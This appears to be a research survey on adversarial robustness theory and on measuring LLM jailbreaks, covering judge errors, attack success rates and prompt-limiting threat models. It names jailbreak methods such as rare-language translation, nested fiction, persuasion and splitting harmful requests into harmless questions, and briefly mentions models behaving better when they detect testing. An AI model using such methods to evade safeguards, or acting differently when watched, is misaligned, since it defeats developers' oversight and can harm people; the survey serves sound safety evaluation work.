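The goal of the bird-or-bicycle contest was a classifier that never makes a confident mistake on a clear picture, but nobody had proved that such a classifier could exist. Learning theorists have since proved related guarantees for simpler classifiers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) guarantees few errors even when the attacker can submit any input. Montasser and colleagues limit the attacker to a perturbation set that the learner doesn't know.

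### Why abstention is not enough

Goldwasser and colleagues' learner receives n labelled training inputs drawn from a distribution P of ordinary data. It also receives a batch of n unlabelled test inputs, any of which the attacker may have chosen. For each test input, it can give a label or abstain.

The learner has to be able to abstain because the training data may contain no information about some inputs. For example, a system trained only on lung scans from before 2019 can't learn to recognise COVID-19.

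Suppose the correct label is positive for every number inside some unknown interval and negative for all others. The positive training examples run from 2 to 5, and the nearest negative ones are 1 and 7. The interval must start between 1 and 2 and end between 5 and 7, so the learner needs to abstain only in those two gaps. It then makes no mistakes, whatever the attacker submits. If the training set is large, it also abstains on few ordinary inputs, because no training inputs fell in the gaps.

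Abstention alone fails when every training example is negative. The interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. A learner that can't see the test inputs must either abstain in all the gaps or risk labelling the whole interval negative. If it takes that risk, an attacker who knows the interval can submit one number from it a thousand times, which is the repetition attack Goodfellow described.

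A learner with access to the whole batch can detect the repetition. It abstains in any gap that contains more than k test inputs and labels everything else negative. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other hypothesis classes. A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers that a learner considers, such as all intervals. Its VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2 because an interval can contain both of two numbers, either one alone, or neither, but it can't contain the outer two of three numbers without the middle one.

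Rejectron trains an ordinary classifier, h, on the labelled data. The attacker then chooses the test batch, knowing h, the training data and the algorithm. Rejectron searches the class for a classifier that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. If the two classifiers disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, Rejectron rejects every input on which they differ and searches again using the remaining inputs. Otherwise it stops, and h labels the remaining inputs.

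In the interval example, suppose h is the interval from 2 to 5 and ε is 5%. The test batch holds 100 numbers, including 30 copies of 6 and 10 copies of 1.5. The interval from 1.5 to 6 also fits the training data, but it disagrees with h on those 40 test inputs. Rejectron therefore rejects all numbers from 1.5 up to 2 and those above 5 up to 6. Every interval that fits the training data agrees with h on the other 60 test inputs, so Rejectron stops.

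The proof that errors are rare assumes that the class contains the true classifier. The true classifier agrees with h on all the training data, so it is always a candidate in the search. If h mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true classifier would disagree with h on those inputs, and Rejectron would have continued.

Wrongful rejections are rare because Rejectron never rejects a training input and finishes within 1/ε rounds. A rule built from so few classifiers of limited VC dimension is unlikely to accept every training input but reject many new inputs from the same distribution.

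### How strong the guarantee is

Suppose the attacker starts with n ordinary test inputs and replaces as many as they like. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron mislabels at most a share ε* of the final batch, and its rule rejects at most a share ε* of the original ordinary inputs, where

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

For intervals, with δ at 1%, ε* is 7.6% for 10,000 training inputs and 0.9% for a million. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). In ordinary learning, where training and test data come from the same distribution, the error shrinks in proportion to d/n. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as much data instead of ten times. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate for every class, and that the learner needs this many test inputs as well as training inputs.

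They call a simpler version PQ learning. Here the test inputs are independent draws from an arbitrary distribution Q, and the learner must keep the sum of its error rate on Q and its rejection rate on P below a chosen limit. The definition doesn't limit rejections on Q, because an attacker could submit only inputs whose labels nobody can infer. Instead, there is a relative bound:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q

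The total variation distance is the smallest share of inputs that would have to change to turn P into Q. If the distance is 0.3 and the learner rejects 1% of ordinary inputs, it rejects at most 31% of test inputs. If P and Q don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the learner may reject every test input.

This goal differs from low robust risk, which requires a classifier to label the altered panda correctly. Rejectron may abstain on it instead. Abstaining is harmless if it keeps a stolen phone locked, but it could be what the attacker wants if it keeps a rival's advertisement off a website. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies systems that imitate an expert and can hand control back to one.

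Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small experiment with eight handwritten lowercase letters. They took one image of each letter that their classifier misclassified and filled half of a test batch with near-copies. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain without seeing the test batch, rejected only 24% of the batch, so it must have accepted more than half of the copies. A simplified version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method trained a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, then rejected the images that looked most like test inputs. It rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it accepted. However, this was a mild test, because thousands of near-identical images are easy to detect.

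The guarantee is much weaker for large models, because VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights. If d is one million, reducing ε* to 10% requires about 6.7 billion labelled training inputs and as many test inputs. Rejectron also needs a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, which can be impractical. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced this subroutine with one that has to tolerate noise in only one of the two labels, and proved that no weaker subroutine is enough for PQ learning.

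Even so, PQ learning is computationally intractable for some basic classes, including halfspaces, which separate two labels with a flat boundary. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that accepting or rejecting the test distribution as a whole is no easier, unless the learner can make assumptions about the training distribution.

Despite these limits, Rejectron is a counterexample to the method reading if a threat model has to include a perturbation set, because neither the algorithm nor its guarantee uses one. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do specify that the learner commits to h before the attacker acts and decides what to reject afterwards. If the learner had to fix its rejections in advance, the attacker could again find one input that h misclassifies and the learner accepts, and repeat it.

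### Learning from an attack oracle

Montasser and colleagues' learner has to label every input. It can access the perturbation set U only through a perfect attack oracle, which finds a successful attack whenever one exists.

Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, uses the oracle to attack the current classifier on each training example. Whenever an attack succeeds, CycleRobust gives the altered input and its original label to an online learner, which updates its classifier after each mistake. CycleRobust stops once it goes through the whole training set without a successful attack. Whether it ever stops depends on how many mistakes the online learner can make.

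The VC dimension doesn't determine this number. A refrigerator monitor might report "warm" at or above some threshold and "cold" below it. If the threshold can be any real number, the class of such monitors has a VC dimension of 1, because it can give a single reading either label but can't label the lower of two readings "warm" and the higher one "cold".

Now suppose an opponent chooses the readings one at a time, and the threshold is known to lie between 0 and 8. The opponent first asks about 4. If the learner answers "warm", the opponent says the right answer was "cold", which puts the threshold above 4, and asks about 6 next. If the learner answers "cold", the opponent says "warm" and asks about 2. The opponent can keep halving the remaining range forever. The learner is wrong every time, yet some threshold always fits all the answers the opponent has given so far.

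The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force in this way. For a class of 1,024 thresholds it is 10, because halving the class ten times leaves one threshold. For thresholds on the real line it is infinite.

Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner with a perfect attack oracle can robustly learn a class for any perturbation set U if and only if the class has finite Littlestone dimension. The algorithm CycleRobust needs a number of training examples roughly proportional to this dimension. For a more complicated algorithm, the number of examples depends only on the VC dimension and a related quantity, but the number of oracle calls can grow exponentially with these two quantities.

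A version of the refrigerator problem shows why an infinite dimension is an obstacle. Suppose ordinary readings are always 2 (cold) or 8 (warm). An attacker can raise a cold reading to any value below a hidden limit a, and lower a warm reading to any value down to a. Only a monitor with its threshold at exactly a is robust. If the learner tries a threshold of 5 and a is higher, the oracle can return a cold reading raised to 5. This reveals only that a is above 5, and further attempts may reveal just as little. More ordinary data wouldn't help, because the learner already knows everything about the unaltered readings.

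Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every class they can represent is finite. A class of N classifiers has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ N. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 settings, so its dimension is at most 32 million. The theorem therefore applies, but its mistake bound could be far too large to be useful.

The oracle is also a strong assumption. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect oracle is generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets. They also analyse imperfect attack programs such as PGD, but the guarantee then covers only future attacks by the same program, so a stronger attack on the same perturbation set could still succeed. The learning algorithm doesn't need direct knowledge of the perturbation set, but someone still has to build the set into the oracle.

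### Choosing among possible perturbation sets

A defender may have partial knowledge of U. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) assume that the learner knows a collection of candidates that includes the true set. If it also has a perfect attack oracle, such a learner can learn some classes of infinite Littlestone dimension. This doesn't contradict Montasser and colleagues, whose theorem is about learners that must succeed for every possible U. Lechner and colleagues also found classes that can be learned without knowing the set or querying an oracle, but only if the learner may abstain.

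*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) gives an explicit bound on the number of mistakes when there are finitely many candidate perturbation sets. In each round, the learner receives an altered input, predicts its label, and then sees the original input and the correct label. It runs one copy of a learning algorithm for each candidate set and predicts by majority vote. After each round it drops the copies that were wrong, and if none are left, it restores them all.

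Each mistake by the majority eliminates at least half of the remaining copies, so there can be at most log₂ G mistakes before a restart. The copy that assumes the true set makes at most L mistakes, where L is a version of the Littlestone dimension that takes the perturbations into account. The total is therefore at most

(L + 1) log₂ G

If L is 3, a learner with 1,000 candidates makes at most 39 mistakes, and doubling the number of candidates raises that limit by only four. Considering many possible attackers therefore adds few mistakes, although running a copy for each one takes computing power. Ashkezari does not resolve what happens when the collection of candidates is infinite or when the learner never sees the original input.

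### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Rejectron needs a batch of test inputs, but many systems must respond to each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of T inputs drawn from an ordinary distribution, into which an attacker can insert any number of others. The learner sees the correct label after each round but never finds out which inputs the attacker inserted. Its total error counts every wrong prediction and every abstention on an ordinary input, but not abstentions on inserted inputs.

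Thresholds become learnable under these rules. Suppose ordinary readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, T is 1,000, and the learner doesn't know the threshold. While the range of possible thresholds is wider than 1/1,000, the learner gives each reading inside it the label that is correct for at least half of the range, so each mistake at least halves the range. After ten mistakes, the range is narrower than 1/1,000, and the learner abstains on every reading inside it from then on. An ordinary reading has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling there, so the expected number of wrongful abstentions over the whole stream is less than one. Without abstention, the attacker could have caused a mistake in every round.

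This strategy works because the learner knows how ordinary readings are distributed. For known distributions, Goel and colleagues proved a total error of order d² log T for any class of VC dimension d. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to d log T mistakes, with at most two wrongful abstentions in expectation.

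The error is much larger if the learner doesn't know the distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that the total error over T rounds must be of order √T for some classes with a VC dimension of 1. In their construction, the attacker might divide 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks, each with a different kind of input. Only one block, chosen at random, contains ordinary data. Each abstention has a 1 in 100 chance of falling in that block, and guessing a label carries roughly the same risk, so the learner can expect a total error of order 100 whatever it does.

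*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d when the distribution is unknown. Its bound on total error over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues later reduced this to √(dT), which is optimal up to a constant factor. For a million rounds and d = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls from about 32,000 errors to 1,000.

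Both guarantees assume that the attacker chooses the inserted inputs in advance. For an attacker who reacts to the learner's answers, the researchers have comparable results only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. What they can prove therefore still depends on when the attacker chooses the inputs, even though the attacker may insert any input.

### The assumption of fixed labels

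An attacker in these models can't change the correct labels. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the same function determines those labels in training and testing. They consider this reasonable for illegal images under US law, where legality depends only on the image, but point out that the law could change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that learning would be meaningless without some relationship between training and test labels.

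Montasser and colleagues instead give every altered input the label of the original, as with a norm ball. If their hidden perturbation set contained an altered 3 that people read as a 5, a perfect attack oracle would count the answer "5" as a mistake, and the learner would train on the wrong label.

Unreliable labels also weaken the guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when the best classifier in the class disagrees with up to 2% of the labels in both the training and test data, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on test data and its rejection rate on ordinary data are both below 5%. For sequential prediction, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) gives guarantees when labels are randomly wrong, but only for threshold classifiers. A learner with reliable labels can rule out any threshold that contradicts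 even one observation, but Heinzler's needs more evidence because any label might be wrong.

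## What is undefined in language-model jailbreaks

Learning theorists can let an attacker submit any input because they assume that every input has a correct label. A language model's free-text reply has no such label. Researchers nevertheless want models to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The goals for a robust classifier f and a jailbreak-proof language model M look similar:

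classifier: for every z in U(x), f(z) = y

language model: for every prompt x, M(x) is not in H

The condition for a language-model jailbreak includes no reference input that the attacker must stay close to, and nobody has agreed on what belongs in H, the set of outputs the model must never produce. With a classifier, anyone who has U(x) and the label y can check mechanically whether an attack succeeded.

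Most of the difficulty with jailbreaks comes from H being unclear. If H were clear, the missing reference input would matter less. The bird-or-bicycle contest had no reference input either, and attackers could submit any picture, but people could tell whether it showed a bird.

### The forbidden set

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines H formally. Each prompt has its own set of impermissible outputs, and a model is secure if it never answers a prompt with an output from that prompt's set. The definition assumes that the attacker and defender both know these sets and can check directly whether an output belongs to one.

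In practice, researchers use a judge, which can be a person or a model, to decide whether an output is forbidden. The survey *SoK* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful if the judge finds that the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original request. This definition doesn't specify how complete or accurate the response has to be. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the field has no standard definition of a valid jailbreak.

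If a model responds to a request for help with a crime by giving confident instructions that wouldn't work, whether the jailbreak succeeded depends on how success is judged. Keyword matching, an early method, counts the reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) would also have labelled it harmful, since its labellers rated whether the model tried to comply, not whether its information was correct. StrongREJECT, a popular set of scoring rules, gives credit for specific and convincing answers, so the reply might score well. A standard based on real danger would exclude it, but applying that standard takes an expert who can tell that the instructions are wrong.

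Developers also forbid different things. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) points out that some benchmarks treat reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models can fail without any attack. Their scores then reflect the developers' rules as well as the models' robustness.

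In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in 160 supposedly harmful requests that an earlier study had based on AI companies' usage policies. The models in that study "failed" on 31% to 52% of the requests without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. The earlier study had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

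Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, suggest measuring how hard it is to make a model depart from its developer's intentions. Because nobody can build a separate test for every developer, they would include only requests that most or all developers consider harmful. This would make comparisons fairer, but the tests would leave out content on which developers disagree.

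A precise definition isn't necessarily a good one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Every judge could apply this rule perfectly, but the scores wouldn't measure safety.

### Prompts without limits

Rando and colleagues argue that researchers studying jailbreaks can't define success, limit the attacker, search reliably for the worst case or judge the results independently. In their view, this makes progress harder to track than it was for image classifiers, where researchers had clear definitions and still made slow progress.

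Norm balls, which limit how much an attacker can change an image, exclude attacks that change the correct answer, such as replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog. One explanation for the lack of a similar limit on jailbreaks is that a harmful output is supposed to be unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no equally natural reason to exclude any prompt. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it.

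Yet a threat model that allows every prompt also allows trivial attacks. For example, a user can paste in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. If H depends only on the output, this counts as a failure, even though the user already had the text and the attack reveals no meaningful new weakness. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is no general standard for which prompts should count.

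One possible fix is to forbid certain combinations of prompt and output, as Glukhov and colleagues' definition allows, but permit exact copying. But a user could supply faulty instructions and ask for corrections. Even if 95% of the reply came from the prompt, the other 5% might make the instructions work. Whether the reply is harmful then depends on what it adds to the user's knowledge, and the text alone may not show this.

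Some researchers see the lack of limits as an improvement because they think the field has moved from toy problems, such as norm balls, to the real one. Rando and colleagues accept that attacks on loosely defined targets are valuable when the potential harm is clear and immediate. But for scientific progress, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, because a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving the general one. Several researchers have since proposed limits on the prompt for this purpose.

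Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. A single output that everyone agrees is forbidden disproves the claim that a model never produces one, even if the boundary of H is vague. The vagueness matters much more for showing that a model is safe, or safer than another model.

Removing the formal limits also doesn't guarantee realistic tests. ICML's *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a workshop talk, argues that research on worst-case attacks has mostly ignored people who pursue a harmful goal over several turns of conversation. A test that lets an attacker write any prompt, but only one, still imposes a limit that many real attackers don't face.

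### Weak searches

PGD attacks an image classifier by following the gradient of its loss. Harmfulness has no formula that an attack could follow in this way, so automated jailbreaks often optimise a substitute, such as the probability that the reply opens with an agreement to help. Beyer and colleagues note that a model can begin this way and then refuse. It can also comply in words that the attack doesn't optimise for, which makes the model seem more robust than it is.

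Rando and colleagues describe the search for attacks as close to random, because an attacker can't change words gradually, and say that human experts often find stronger attacks than programs do. Humans no longer have this advantage everywhere. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest known attack on deployed safeguards is automated.

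Small errors can also weaken a search without anyone noticing. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama 2, an older open model, with and without correct handling of one invisible spacing symbol. The attack succeeded on 91% of 100 requests with the symbol and 63% without it. Anyone who had run only the faulty version would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Researchers have a simple check for faulty attacks on image classifiers. They remove the perturbation limit, and if the attack still fails, it must be faulty, because an attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't carry over to language models, because the prompt already has no limit and automated attacks still often fail. An evaluator can't easily tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the search was poor.

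### Judges and attack success rates

Researchers summarise the judge's decisions as an attack success rate, often calculated per request instead of per attempt. The judge is usually another language model because human labels are expensive. Rando and colleagues call this circular, since the evaluator relies on a second model to settle the undefined part of the problem.

This circularity can produce perfect scores. If a developer filters out every reply that a judge model classifies as harmful, and an evaluator then tests the system with the same judge, the measured attack success rate is zero, however many harmful replies the judge misses. Rando and colleagues warn that a filter similar to the judge can have nearly the same effect.

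Even an independent judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and e the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

tα + e(1 − α)

Reporting a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to make two systems comparable. In one example, both systems have a true jailbreak success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge flags 76% of successful jailbreaks (t) and 16% of failed attempts (e), which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%.

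Beyer and colleagues looked for such differences in 5,269,564 model outputs. They ran ten attacks on 25 models using 300 requests from HarmBench, a common benchmark, and scored the outputs with two popular judges. One judge was consistently stricter. A uniform gap between the judges wouldn't affect rankings, but this one varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. They had no human labels for these outputs, so the comparison shows that at least one judge was wrong or used a different standard, but not which one.

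They also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. They estimated from a chart that an automated judge had rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a statistically significant difference. Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, a difference that isn't significant. The judge had underrated the safety of both models, Claude's more than o1's.

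*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides the largest check of judge models against human labels, with more than 6,000 labelled responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges did little better than chance. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

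That result covers only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. The sample left out the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy across all responses would probably be much higher. But researchers count flagged responses as successful attacks, so mistakes on them directly inflate the success rate.

Model judges can be reliable when nobody is attacking and the question is clear. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested ten reasoning models and found them 96.5% accurate on average at deciding whether answers were correct. Their ratings of sentiment and toxicity differed from human ratings by an average of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. Newer judges may therefore do better on jailbreaks than the ones in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but they will still need a standard for judging them.

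### The same attack at 96% and 3%

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models using 50 harmful requests. It scored the results with keyword matching, a trained classifier, and a larger language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Each figure below combines 150 cases, 50 for each model.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
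|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks under the first two methods and the least successful under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contained no refusal, so keyword matching counted them as successes.

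None of the three methods is always the strictest. The classifier found no successes for nested fiction, while grading with the StrongREJECT instructions gave 56 in 150. Without independent labels, nobody can say how much of this disagreement comes from errors and how much from different definitions of success.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack generated 392 responses per request and kept the most promising one, while the rival generated one. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. The comparison therefore couldn't show that the new attack was better.

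Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, an attacker who collects 100 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a comparison in which the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on repeated sampling and had the lowest rate after correction for false positives.

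Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. Keyword matching counted at least one success for every request, while the StrongREJECT instructions did so for half of them and an informal reading of the responses for about 42%. Much of the 100% success rate therefore came from misjudged responses, but repetition also appears to have produced real failures in a model that had refused at first.

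### Model rankings that change with the judge

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the same model had the highest overall success rate under every judge. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found that changing the judge could also change a model's rank. They sent 250 prompts of five kinds to each of seven open models and scored the replies with two judges. One was a set of rules that treated very short replies and replies with listed refusal phrases as safe. The other was a language model that sorted replies into harmful, partly harmful, refusing and confused.

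| Model | Rules | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| All models | 27.0% | 29.1% | 2.6% |

Under the rules, Llama-3.1 looked like the most vulnerable of the seven models and more than twice as vulnerable as its predecessor, Llama-3. Under the language-model judge, the two had almost equal attack success rates, the lowest of the seven. The results differed partly because the rules matched refusals with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, and so counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1's refusals as successful attacks. Correcting these alone would lower its rate under the rules from 40.8% to about 21%.

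Fixing the apostrophes corrects an error, but the last two columns differ only in whether partial help counts. With the same judge and the same replies, the overall rate is 29.1% if it counts and 2.6% if it doesn't. A better judge can't settle which figure is right, because someone first has to decide whether partial help belongs in H. Niloy and Rahaman chose to include it after seeing the judge's results. They haven't validated either judge, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the language-model judge did.

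These results support the measurement reading for jailbreaks if a threat model includes the standard of success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend specifying that standard, the range of harmful requests, and the attack conditions, then checking the judge separately for each model and attack. Human labels can correct a judge only after the labelers have agreed on what to look for.

Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing case. A perfectly objective measure may be impossible because language is ambiguous, researchers keep improving their judges, and other areas of machine learning, such as image generation, have advanced quickly with flawed measures. This is a good reason to trust large differences that appear under several judges, such as Mistral's high rate in both of Niloy and Rahaman's measures, but not claims based on small differences under one judge.

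Rando and colleagues think newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but warn that average improvement doesn't imply security against the worst case. Zhu and colleagues report that safeguards have become more robust, but that the strongest attack still gets past them with little loss of the model's abilities. Safeguards have therefore improved, but not enough to satisfy a condition that covers every prompt.

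### Harmful requests in harmless parts

Some researchers think that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images correctly. A classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole but never give a cat that label, so the right answer depends on the input. A language model only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, whatever the context.

A model could trivially meet this goal, taken literally, by refusing every request, because it would then never produce anything in H. The bird-or-bicycle contest avoided this problem by limiting abstentions. For a general-purpose model, someone would have to decide which refusals are excessive, which again requires deciding where H ends.

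Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms. An attacker can split a harmful request into questions that look harmless and combine the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that such an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because the model answers these questions without being tricked. Every output can lie outside H even though the attacker gets what they wanted.

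Glukhov and colleagues therefore propose measuring what the attacker learns. For a question with a known answer, let p be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer beforehand, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leaked information is

p′ × log(p′ / p)

If the attacker's confidence in the answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leak is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leak is only about 0.02 because the attacker's final confidence is still below 1%.

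They tested this measure on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, using two attacker models and comparing split requests with a conventional jailbreak. The attacker learned more from split requests in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Multiple-choice questions make the measurement possible, but choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

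This approach replaces a set of forbidden outputs with a set of forbidden knowledge, so someone still has to specify what the attacker must not learn. They also have to estimate what the attacker already knew, because the same answer could be a serious leak to a beginner and worthless to an expert.

A defence against harmful requests split into several questions has to consider the answers together. This will also affect innocent users, because a chemistry student and an attacker may ask the same question. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism that limits how much harmful information the answers leak also makes the model less useful. Other researchers have proved broader impossibility results about filtering, which depend on how they define the forbidden outcome.

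### Defences that read internal representations

A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Some defences check these numbers for patterns that accompany harmful content, then block or redirect the response. A method called circuit breakers trains the model to produce incoherent text when it encounters unsafe content.

These defences don't need a perturbation set. They respond to the model's internal state, so in principle they could stop a harmful reply however the attacker phrased the prompt. If they worked reliably, they would be evidence against the version of the method reading that requires a limit on inputs.

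They still need a definition of H. Researchers find the relevant pattern by comparing the model's internal states on harmful and harmless examples. Whoever labels the examples specifies H, much as Wong and Kolter specified a perturbation set through pairs of images. *AISA* (2026) tries to use a safety awareness that the model already has, but it still defines a jailbreak as a prompt that elicits harmful, unsafe or policy-violating content. If the model's concept of harm differs from its developer's, the developer needs a separate standard to discover this.

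Rando and colleagues doubt that the defences are reliable, because later attacks defeated similar detectors for adversarial images. Early attacks on the language-model detectors have also succeeded.

Circuit breakers can make evaluation harder. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges wrongly flag responses from models with circuit breakers more often than those from ordinary models, so a judge may count an attack as successful when the defence worked.

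Beyer and colleagues nevertheless see a possible advantage in studying internal representations. A model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and a judge that reads only its outputs could miss this. The model's internal representations might reveal the difference, but researchers would first have to show that the internal pattern tracks harmful content, using examples they had already agreed were harmful or harmless.

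## Jailbreak threat models that limit the prompt

Some researchers have tried to give jailbreak research its own perturbation set by limiting how unnatural a prompt may be, how much text an attacker may add to a harmful request, or how many messages the attacker may send. These limits don't define which outputs are forbidden, so the studies still rely on a judge or a filter to determine which outputs are harmful.

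### Perplexity from word counts

Many automated jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to a request. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, exclude the strangest of these by limiting perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They calculate it from counts of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, and they use pairs. The probability that token b follows token a is

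P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

The counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. Boreiko and colleagues add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from this collection doesn't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a string of W tokens is then

[ 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w_W | w_(W−1)) ]^(1/(W−1))

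A string of four words has three pairs, so its perplexity is the cube root of the product. With invented probabilities:

| String | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please water the plants | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 100 |
| water please plants the | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |

A perplexity of 100 means that each new word was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between 100 equally likely words.

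In Boreiko and colleagues' threat model, an attacker may submit any prompt in which every run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276. They chose this threshold because 99.9% of ten million runs of ordinary text fell below it. None of 95 nonsense strings from an earlier attack met this limit. The researchers computed perplexity from counts of token pairs because even ordinary text contains many longer sequences too rare to appear in the counts.

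The attacker also gets only one message and can't change the developer's standing instructions or write the beginning of the model's reply, but they may know everything about the model.

Earlier perplexity filters used a language model instead of counts. Boreiko and colleagues object that different models assign different perplexities to the same text, so the set of permitted prompts would depend on the model under attack. A neural network's scores are also hard to explain and open to adversarial examples, whereas with counts anyone can look up which pair of tokens made a prompt fail. Attacks also take less computation to run against a count-based filter. The strongest attack succeeded on 62% of 50 requests against either filter, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation when the filter used Llama 2's own perplexity. An evaluator with limited computation could have mistaken that difference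 for robustness.

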